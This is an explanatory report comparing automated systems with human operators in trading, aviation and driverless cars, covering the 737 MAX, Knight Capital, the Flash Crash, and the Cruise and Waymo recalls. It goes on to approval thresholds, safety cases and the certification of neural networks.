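Whether a trading program outperforms human traders depends on the measure, since trading has no equivalent of aviation's crash rate. For the firm that owns the program, outperforming usually means making more profit or completing clients' orders at a lower cost. For other investors, one measure is the spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell a share. If a share costs $20.04 to buy and sells for $20.00, someone who buys it and immediately sells it loses four cents. Another measure is price discovery, or how quickly prices reflect new information. Neither the spread nor price discovery measures how the market behaves on its worst days.

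*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011), is the best-known attempt to measure the benefits. The researchers used a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, when the exchange began to publish new quotes automatically instead of having staff do it by hand, starting with some shares before others. Faster quotes helped computers much more than people, so the researchers could separate the effect of the programs from other differences between shares. Simply comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading would mislead, because programs may be used more for shares that are already cheap to trade.

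Spreads narrowed, especially for large companies' stocks, and quotes reflected more information before anyone traded on it. This is strong evidence of a benefit in ordinary conditions, but the researchers left open whether the benefit would hold in turbulent or falling markets. The trading programs used in 2003 were also much simpler than today's AI.

In *Rise of the Machines* (2014), Alain Chaboud and colleagues found similar benefits in currency markets. Computer trading reduced how often exchange rates were inconsistent with one another, such as when a trader could profit by changing dollars to euros, euros to yen and yen back to dollars. They also found signs that the programs' strategies were highly correlated. This did not harm the market on average, though rare crises may not show up in an average.

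Competition on speed can also make trading more expensive for investors. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied races between trading firms on the London Stock Exchange, which typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, so the firms were keeping part of the benefit that faster trading could have brought to investors.

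### Whether similar models trade alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar AI models or data could take the same positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many banks to misjudge the same risk. The committee accepted that AI could also make markets more efficient.

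The mechanism behind this warning is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the size of its effect. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data. Regulators may therefore be unable to tell how many firms depend on the same model until those firms act at the same time.

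*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve System economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, offers some reassurance about herding, in which traders copy one another. Hansen and Lee repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, but they herded more when the researchers instructed them to maximise profit. Models can also trade alike without copying anyone if they interpret the same news in the same way, and the experiment does not rule this out.

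### Where machines gained authority first

In aviation, machines first gained authority over pilots in narrow tasks where a person had too little time to act and a false alarm did little harm. Auto GCAS fits this pattern best, although its false alarms do little harm only because its designers made them rare and brief. TCAS fits it at cruising height, where an unnecessary command usually means a small change of altitude. It loses its authority near the ground, where an unnecessary command could disrupt a landing.

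Autoland fits less well, because flying to an airport and landing takes many minutes and involves many decisions. It gained authority because its intended passengers have no other pilot, so it only has to do better than an aircraft with nobody flying it. That is a far lower standard than the human benchmark. The same standard applies to Auto GCAS when the F-16's pilot is unconscious. Success in these cases is therefore weak evidence that a machine should replace a healthy pilot. The sample is also only three systems, and it leaves out any that never entered service.

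Trading programs meet the first two conditions. Updating a quote is a narrow task, and no person can do it in a few millionths of a second. But a mistaken order can be very expensive, as shown by the 2010 Flash Crash and the faulty software that nearly ruined Knight Capital in 2012. Firms adopted the programs anyway because faster trading earned more money, and a firm that kept human traders would have lost business to its rivals. Firms did not first have to show that the programs made fewer dangerous errors than people, and part of the cost of an error fell on other investors.

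Automatic risk controls in finance follow the aviation pattern much more closely. A limit on order size performs one check, works faster than any supervisor and does little harm when it blocks a legitimate trade, because the trader can resubmit the order. Such limits stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken basket of orders in 2022, when human monitoring failed.

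## Design faults and failures shared by every copy

Every copy of an automated system has the same design, so any design fault missed in testing will be in every copy that enters service. Official investigators have traced several such faults step by step. Most caused harm only in combination with another problem, such as a broken sensor, an installation mistake or a wrong assumption about how people would react.

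### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward and higher. When the nose is high, they tend to push it higher. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

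The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and a system with that rating could depend on a single sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds. It tested this by moving the tail in a simulator, but the NTSB reported in 2019 that the tests had not included a sensor failure, which would also set off several alarms. A congressional committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

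On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had set it wrongly. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

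The same aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, eventually turned off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. They did not mention this step in their report, and mechanics did not find the faulty sensor. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and that an alert meant to warn that the sensors disagreed did not work on most planes of that model.

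Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The crew had turned off the motor that moves the tail surface, as Boeing advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false sensor reading, while the NTSB thought a bird strike more likely and wanted more attention to the crew's actions. Both agreed that MCAS had acted on a false reading from one sensor.

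MCAS was conventional software, and every flight had pilots on board. One crew rescued its aircraft, and the designers of an aircraft without pilots could not have counted on such a rescue. But they also could not have justified using a single sensor by assuming that somebody would react in time. The crashes are therefore better evidence against relying on untested human supervision than against unsupervised automation.

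### Knight Capital's old code

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. In an order of October 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the loss back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
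2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded. Power Peg needed this count to know when to stop, but nobody tested it after the move.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
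5. When the market opened, orders with the signal reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer received the count.

Knight's faulty code received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders in response, which led to about four million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it.

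The engineers' first attempted repair made the losses worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the old code responded to the signal on all eight servers instead of one.

Human traders could not have made four million mistaken trades in 45 minutes. But simple automatic checks could have stopped the program almost immediately. Similar checks later blocked most of Citigroup's mistaken order.

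### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall to a large order from a mutual fund company. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

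According to the regulators, this rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next. If firms then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

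The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In the share market, where many firms had withdrawn their normal quotes, some trades took place at one cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Not everyone accepts this account. The exchange that ran the futures market argued that the fund company's order was too small a part of the day's trading to explain the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market, but he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the high-speed firms had traded much as they had on the previous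 three days.

If the regulators were right, the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another. None of them needed to malfunction, and each could have passed a test on its own. Testing each company's software separately is therefore not enough when many automated systems share a market or a road. A pause like the five-second one may be a partial remedy, but an aircraft in flight cannot pause, and a car that stops suddenly can become a hazard.

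### Cruise's misclassified collision

In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a response that suits many minor crashes. The car had braked, hit her and stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to move out of traffic. A camera captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not identify them correctly, and the car pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph.

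Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered only about five million driverless miles by then. The zero-failure rule requires 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate, so it is unsurprising that road experience had not exposed the fault.

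Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, so nobody knows how well the change would have worked on public roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the DMV believed Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at first. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. A regulator that relies on a company to report its own faults needs a way to check those reports, such as access to the original video.

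### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to do so to the combination of an existing feature, meant to avoid holding up buses, and a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past it.

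Waymo deployed this release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued, in the first event Waymo later linked to the fault. The company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, but accepted that the cars should behave better around buses.

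The violations continued. In a letter to Waymo that November, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one case a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, but some of those cars may not have received the correction yet. A delay in receiving it can't explain an incident on 1 December, which a district official described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By late January the count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

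At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The new software could not have prevented this violation if it still let a remote worker's mistake override a correct decision to stop.

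On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The same article reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

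These facts show that the correction was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction lasted nearly a year and the fleet grew. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the two months before the correction and 30 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to about three.

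The violation rate in Austin also seems to have fallen. The district recorded four more violations in about nine weeks after its November letter. Allowing three weeks for holidays, the earlier rate would have produced about nine violations. If that rate had not changed, the Poisson calculation gives about a 5% chance of four or fewer. This is only suggestive, because the number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may have changed.

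### Floods, dark signals and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected the water and slowed, but did not stop. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and attributes the fault to their driving system, which might slow for dangerous water on faster roads without stopping. Waymo told The Next Web (2026) that it had identified an area for improvement and was adding safeguards.

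Waymo's cars had a different problem during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals. Because the cars depended on a shared service, they could get stuck together even if each handled its own intersection safely. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send ten. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another half an hour. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

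The freeway faults were more persistent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five on the same day, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, installed new software in June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

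The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, with eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. On 11 November, California's DMV began barring Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had continued after earlier corrections.

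Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide. It told Paoletto (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026) that nobody had been hurt at the California construction site and that it was working with the state to resume service. It then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. The recall over hand-directed traffic follows a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer whose directions it had been following. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo has corrected the fault involving hand-directed traffic but is still working on the one involving closed lanes.

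| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive from 20 April 2026, with permanent correction to follow |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway service from November 2026, with correction to follow |
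| Misjudging hand signals from officers | 4,488 | New software by 6 November 2026 |

Recalls of ordinary parts often affect only the vehicles fitted with parts from a bad batch. But for the school-bus, flood and construction-zone faults, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. It had given the same estimate for the 1,212 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

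### Why the crash rate did not reveal these faults

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so neither added to its crash count. Even a collision in a closed freeway lane would not have affected its published comparison with human drivers, which leaves out freeways. Waymo's cars can have far fewer crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets and still have a serious fault that does not appear in the comparison.

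The fault has caused no collisions and little harm so far, but the number of incidents is small. Austin's 23 violations and the six that Atlanta's schools recorded make 29. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure rule, 29 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of almost 10% per pass. The true risk is probably much lower, because Waymo's cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, but 29 passes are too few to show how much lower.

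Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations in one school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these counts don't show that Waymo's cars behaved better. A fair comparison would divide the violations by the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Waymo reviewed information about human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the figures.

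### How shared faults change the odds

In the earlier comparison of 1,000 independent drivers with 1,000 identical cars, each driver and each car had a 0.1% chance of a crash-causing error on a given day, so both groups averaged one error a day. The standard deviation for the drivers is about one error, so most days have between zero and two. The identical cars either all make the error or all avoid it, so their standard deviation is about 32.

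Most real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If n cars each have a probability p of an error, and the correlation between any two cars is r, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between any two cars (r) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 |

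Even a small correlation between failures matters in a large fleet. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two cars, but across 1,000 cars it more than triples the spread in the total number of failures.

Correlation also makes an error-free record weaker evidence of safety. The identical cars have a 69% chance of completing a year without an error, since 0.999^365 is about 0.69. An assessor who treated the year as 365,000 independent car-days would apply the zero-failure rule and conclude that the error rate was below one in 120,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a year without an error would be practically impossible for independent drivers.

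But copies that share a design fault can still fail at different times. Waymo's cars all had the school-bus fault, but each could fail only when it met a stopped school bus, and this happened on different days. The MAX fault likewise caused a failure only on a flight with a false sensor reading. Because such failures happen one at a time, the first ones can reveal the fault before most copies have failed. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

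Simultaneous failures require a shared trigger as well as a shared fault. The San Francisco power cut and the construction zone that seven cars entered on 18 May were both shared triggers. A shared trigger can also cause human errors, as when sudden ice makes many drivers skid on the same morning. But drivers differ in skill, caution and speed, so some slow down in time. Cars with the same software are more likely to respond in the same way.

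In some settings, errors that happen together can do more harm than the same average number spread over time. A city with enough ambulances for one crash a day could not cope with 1,000 crashes at once. Similarly, a financial market can absorb 1,000 mistaken sell orders spread over a year more easily than 1,000 in one minute, when each order pushes the price down for the next.

### Correcting every copy at once

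The main reply to this objection is that when a company finds a fault in one car, it can correct the software and send it to the whole fleet within days. The violations by Austin's human drivers can't be corrected this way, because when one driver learns from a mistake, millions of others do not.

The 737 MAX case supports this reply, but only from the second crash onward. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to warn their pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came 132 days after the first. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it return until November 2020, 20 months later. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. MCAS could act only once each time the nose rose too high, and pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the controls. Pilots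 also had to complete simulator training.

This correction appears to have worked. The MAX had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights before the grounding, and none in several million flights from its return to the end of 2025. At a rate of two crashes per million flights, the chance of even three million flights without a crash would have been about one in 400. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new software and how much from the training.

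Waymo corrected its school-bus software much faster, completing the installation 56 days after the first known event, but a fast correction is less useful if the diagnosis is incomplete. The new software addressed the car's tendency to move out of a bus's way and improved some other behaviour around buses, yet violations continued for months. Waymo's June 2026 freeway software also failed to prevent further incidents. The MAX returned to service after a long outside review, while Waymo's cars were back on the freeways 38 days after the May incidents, so the difference in results does not necessarily mean that cars are harder to correct than aircraft.

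Updating every copy at once can also spread a fault to all of them. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced the school-bus problem, and Knight's attempted repair spread its problem from one server to eight. A correction therefore needs nearly as much checking as the original system.

Stopping or restricting the fleet is more dependable because engineers don't have to understand the fault first. Waymo limited driving near possible floods on the day its car was swept away, and it has twice removed its cars from freeways while it looked for causes. It would be impossible to take the human drivers who make a particular mistake off the road this quickly. But someone has to decide to stop or restrict the fleet. Regulators could have prevented the second MAX crash by grounding the plane after the Lion Air crash.

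### Evidence that would answer the objection

A company could answer much of the objection by publishing failures that do not cause crashes and how many times its cars faced the situation. For school buses, it would count every encounter with a stopped bus and every illegal pass. If the cars met 10,000 stopped buses and passed none illegally, the zero-failure rule would put the violation rate below three in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Cameras on the same buses could provide a human benchmark if they also counted the drivers who stopped.

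The same counts would show whether a correction had worked. If cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 100 before the new software, about 300 encounters without a violation would show that the rate had fallen, and 3,000 would show that it had fallen at least tenfold. Such counts would be much more informative than Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act.

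Critics also worry about faults that nobody has imagined. Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind, using a rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The probability is roughly the share of past failures whose kind has occurred only once. If a fleet has had 40 failures, and ten were each the only one of their kind, the probability is about a quarter. If the probability falls towards zero as the fleet grows, unforeseen failures are becoming less of a concern. The rule assumes that failures are independent and the system stays the same, so an assessor should count seven cars entering one construction zone as a single failure and restart the count after a major update.

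Past miles offer little reassurance that many cars won't fail at once, unless those miles included whatever would trigger the failure. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars have had about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark predicts. A single event that caused such crashes in 1.2% of its 4,488 vehicles would cancel out that reduction. Better evidence would show that a fault can't cause that many crashes at once, for example because a separate back-up system can stop the car or because new software goes to only a few cars at first.

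A limited release can catch a fault only if the few cars that receive it meet the situation that exposes the fault. Waymo's August 2025 release had been out for about a month before the first known school-bus event. If 100 trial cars each met one stopped school bus a week, they would need 30 weeks to collect 3,000 encounters.

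## Standards of approval and the safety case

To approve a driverless taxi or an automated cockpit, a regulator needs a threshold for how safe the system must be. Regulators and engineers use several thresholds, and a system can meet one but not another.

### Five thresholds for one taxi

The least demanding threshold requires a system to be safer than the average human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for the higher safety level of "careful and competent" drivers, a group that excludes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Engineering standards instead require the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. Aviation uses the equivalent level of safety and a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

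Waymo's taxis show how much depends on the choice.

| Threshold | What it demands of the taxi | How Waymo's record compares |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | A crash rate below the human benchmark | Passes on injury crashes, undecided on deaths |
| Careful and competent driver | The safety of sober, attentive drivers who obey the law | Probably passes on injury crashes, but school buses and closed lanes count against it |
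| Absence of unreasonable risk | An acceptable level of risk from every known hazard | Waymo judges that it passes, but has since recalled cars for several faults |
| Equivalent level of safety | At least the safety of the human-driven taxi it replaces | Needs a benchmark for taxi drivers, who may be safer or less safe than average |
| One catastrophic failure per billion hours | About 75 billion miles at 25 mph without one, by the zero-failure rule | Has driven less than half of 1% of that distance |

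The aviation target would be about 300 times stricter than the present death rate on American roads. That makes sense for an airliner, where one failure can kill hundreds, but a city that applied it to automated taxis would keep human drivers who are much more dangerous than the taxis it rejected.

A standard of "absence of unreasonable risk" can cover harms that a crash rate misses, such as a stopped taxi that delays an ambulance. But somebody has to decide which harms count and how much of each is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* found that neither the UN nor the EU regulation settles which kinds of harm to include, so it is unclear how developers should handle anything beyond overall accident figures.

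### Britain's careful and competent driver

The British Act also requires automated vehicles to make the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for applying the Act. The consultation on these principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

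The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for now. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years, and some local collision records are unreliable. Crash counts also come too late, because the minister has to authorise a vehicle before it has built up a record. The draft therefore describes how a vehicle should behave. For example, it should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond safely to instructions from emergency services, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

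Examiners can test such behaviour before a vehicle enters service. Two of these principles cover entering closed lanes and misjudging officers' hand signals, faults for which Waymo has recalled its cars. The principle about groups also addresses Koopman's concern about risk hot spots. The safety charity RoSPA had warned the department that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

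The weak point is the department's inference that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. A human driving test relies on a similar inference, which works fairly well because a person who can handle one junction can usually handle another. But a machine may pass the same test and still have a fault that no examiner thought to look for. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the minister to report every year on how the vehicles have performed.

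Some respondents wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent". The department replied that nobody has defined one that regulators could measure, and that it would exceed a new UN regulation, which also uses "careful and competent" and could take effect in early 2027. To make the phrase more exact for automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering using the skill of a driver who would qualify to train as a driving examiner as the benchmark.

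### A pedestrian steps out

Developers usually argue that they have met a threshold through a safety case. Waymo published its method in 2023 but not the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, describe their work as a methods paper rather than a results paper. Their method implies a chain of claims like this one, for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van:

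1. The driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk.
2. This is true of each of three kinds of hazard: architectural ones, such as a blind spot between sensors; behavioural ones, such as driving too close to people; and operational ones, such as a stranger tampering with a car.
3. Among the behavioural hazards, the taxi responds well when a pedestrian suddenly enters its path.
4. Across a group of similar scenarios, the software does at least as well as the attentive-driver model on collisions and on serious injuries.
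5. Simulations of the software version that Waymo intends to release show this result, and track tests support the simulator.

The fourth step is the acceptance criterion, the measurable condition that decides whether the claim stands. Favarò and colleagues classify such criteria along five dimensions, so that reviewers can see which situations lack one: how severe the harm could be, whether the taxi started the conflict or responded to it, which capability is under test, whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state, and whether the criterion applies to single events or only to totals. The criterion above covers a potentially severe conflict that someone else started, with every sensor working, and applies to the total for a group of scenarios. It does not cover driving with a failed sensor, which needs its own claim and evidence.

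The safety case should also contain a claim that the taxi slows down where parked vehicles block its view, because braking well is only part of protecting pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 25 mph. If the software takes one second to respond and then brakes as hard as the attentive-driver model, the taxi needs about 19 metres to stop and hits her at more than 17 mph. At 20 mph it needs about 14 metres and stops in time. Kusano and colleagues describe a further check, a review of how each new operating domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios Waymo has added or carried over.

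A claim about avoiding collisions also doesn't cover what the car does after one. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian by moving after the impact. A good safety case would have included a claim that the car stays still whenever somebody might be underneath it, and looking for evidence to support that claim might have exposed the fault.

Waymo now uses twelve criteria to decide whether a deployment is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats that decision as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after every safety measure. But Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case, so two developers could both declare their cars ready on different grounds.

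### Who checks the developer's argument

A developer that writes its own safety case has a strong interest in the conclusion. Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because their authors tend to look for evidence that a system is safe, often after designing it, and leave out evidence that it isn't. Favarò and colleagues cite her criticism and hope that publishing Waymo's method will help answer it. It helps only a little, because readers who see the method but not the results cannot tell whether Waymo left out unfavourable evidence.

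Waymo also brought in the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety case programme. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme met an international standard and an industry consortium's guidance. This is useful evidence that Waymo follows a serious procedure, but the audit covered how Waymo creates and manages its claims, so it is not an independent finding that every claim is true. It also did not prevent the faults that led to the later recalls.

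In 2021 Waymo proposed that American regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. Britain plans to give outsiders a larger role, with technical approval of the vehicle, a separate authorisation and supervision once it is in service. The developer will still produce most of the evidence, because only it has the software and the test records. A regulator can reduce bias in that evidence by demanding the results of failed tests as well as successful ones, choosing some scenarios itself, and checking later failures against the hazards listed in the safety case.

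### Certification after the 737 MAX

The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. After the two 737 MAX crashes exposed Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Under the act, the FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features of large aircraft until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

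Applicants must also disclose safety-critical information, as the FAA explains in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*. This requirement addresses another failure in the MAX case, in which important facts about MCAS did not reach everyone who needed them.

The 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, went through the stricter process. The FAA approved it on 3 August 2026 after almost ten years of review (FAA, 2026). FAA staff carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The agency also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the system that keeps ice off the engines. A review this thorough takes too long to repeat for each release when a company updates its driving software several times a year.

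### Why trained networks resist aviation's software rules

Aviation software starts from written requirements. Engineers divide a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each program, and then write code to meet them. For example, if an aircraft must warn its crew when it flies too slowly, a reviewer can point to the lines of code that compare the speed with the limit, name the requirement they satisfy and check that a test runs them. Code that matches no requirement is suspect, because it may do something nobody wants. Such a review should catch code like Knight Capital's abandoned Power Peg function.

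A neural network that recognises runways in camera images gets its behaviour from thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted until the network gave good answers on training images. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that nobody can trace those weights to higher-level requirements. Engineers also can't easily list the ways the network might fail, because they may not be able to identify its odd behaviour in advance. Another standard check is whether tests have exercised every part of the program, but it loses its value here because almost any image exercises most of the network.

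Regulators therefore want evidence about the data and the training. EASA (2026) asks how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, how the model performs on unfamiliar and abnormal inputs, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance once the model is in service. It also says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough. The FAA also expects extensive stress testing. These tests can reveal many faults, but no practical amount of testing can prove the very low failure rates required in aviation.

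The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess each version of a fixed network before its release. If a system changes in flight, they would have to assess the learning process itself, and the FAA regards that as a research problem.

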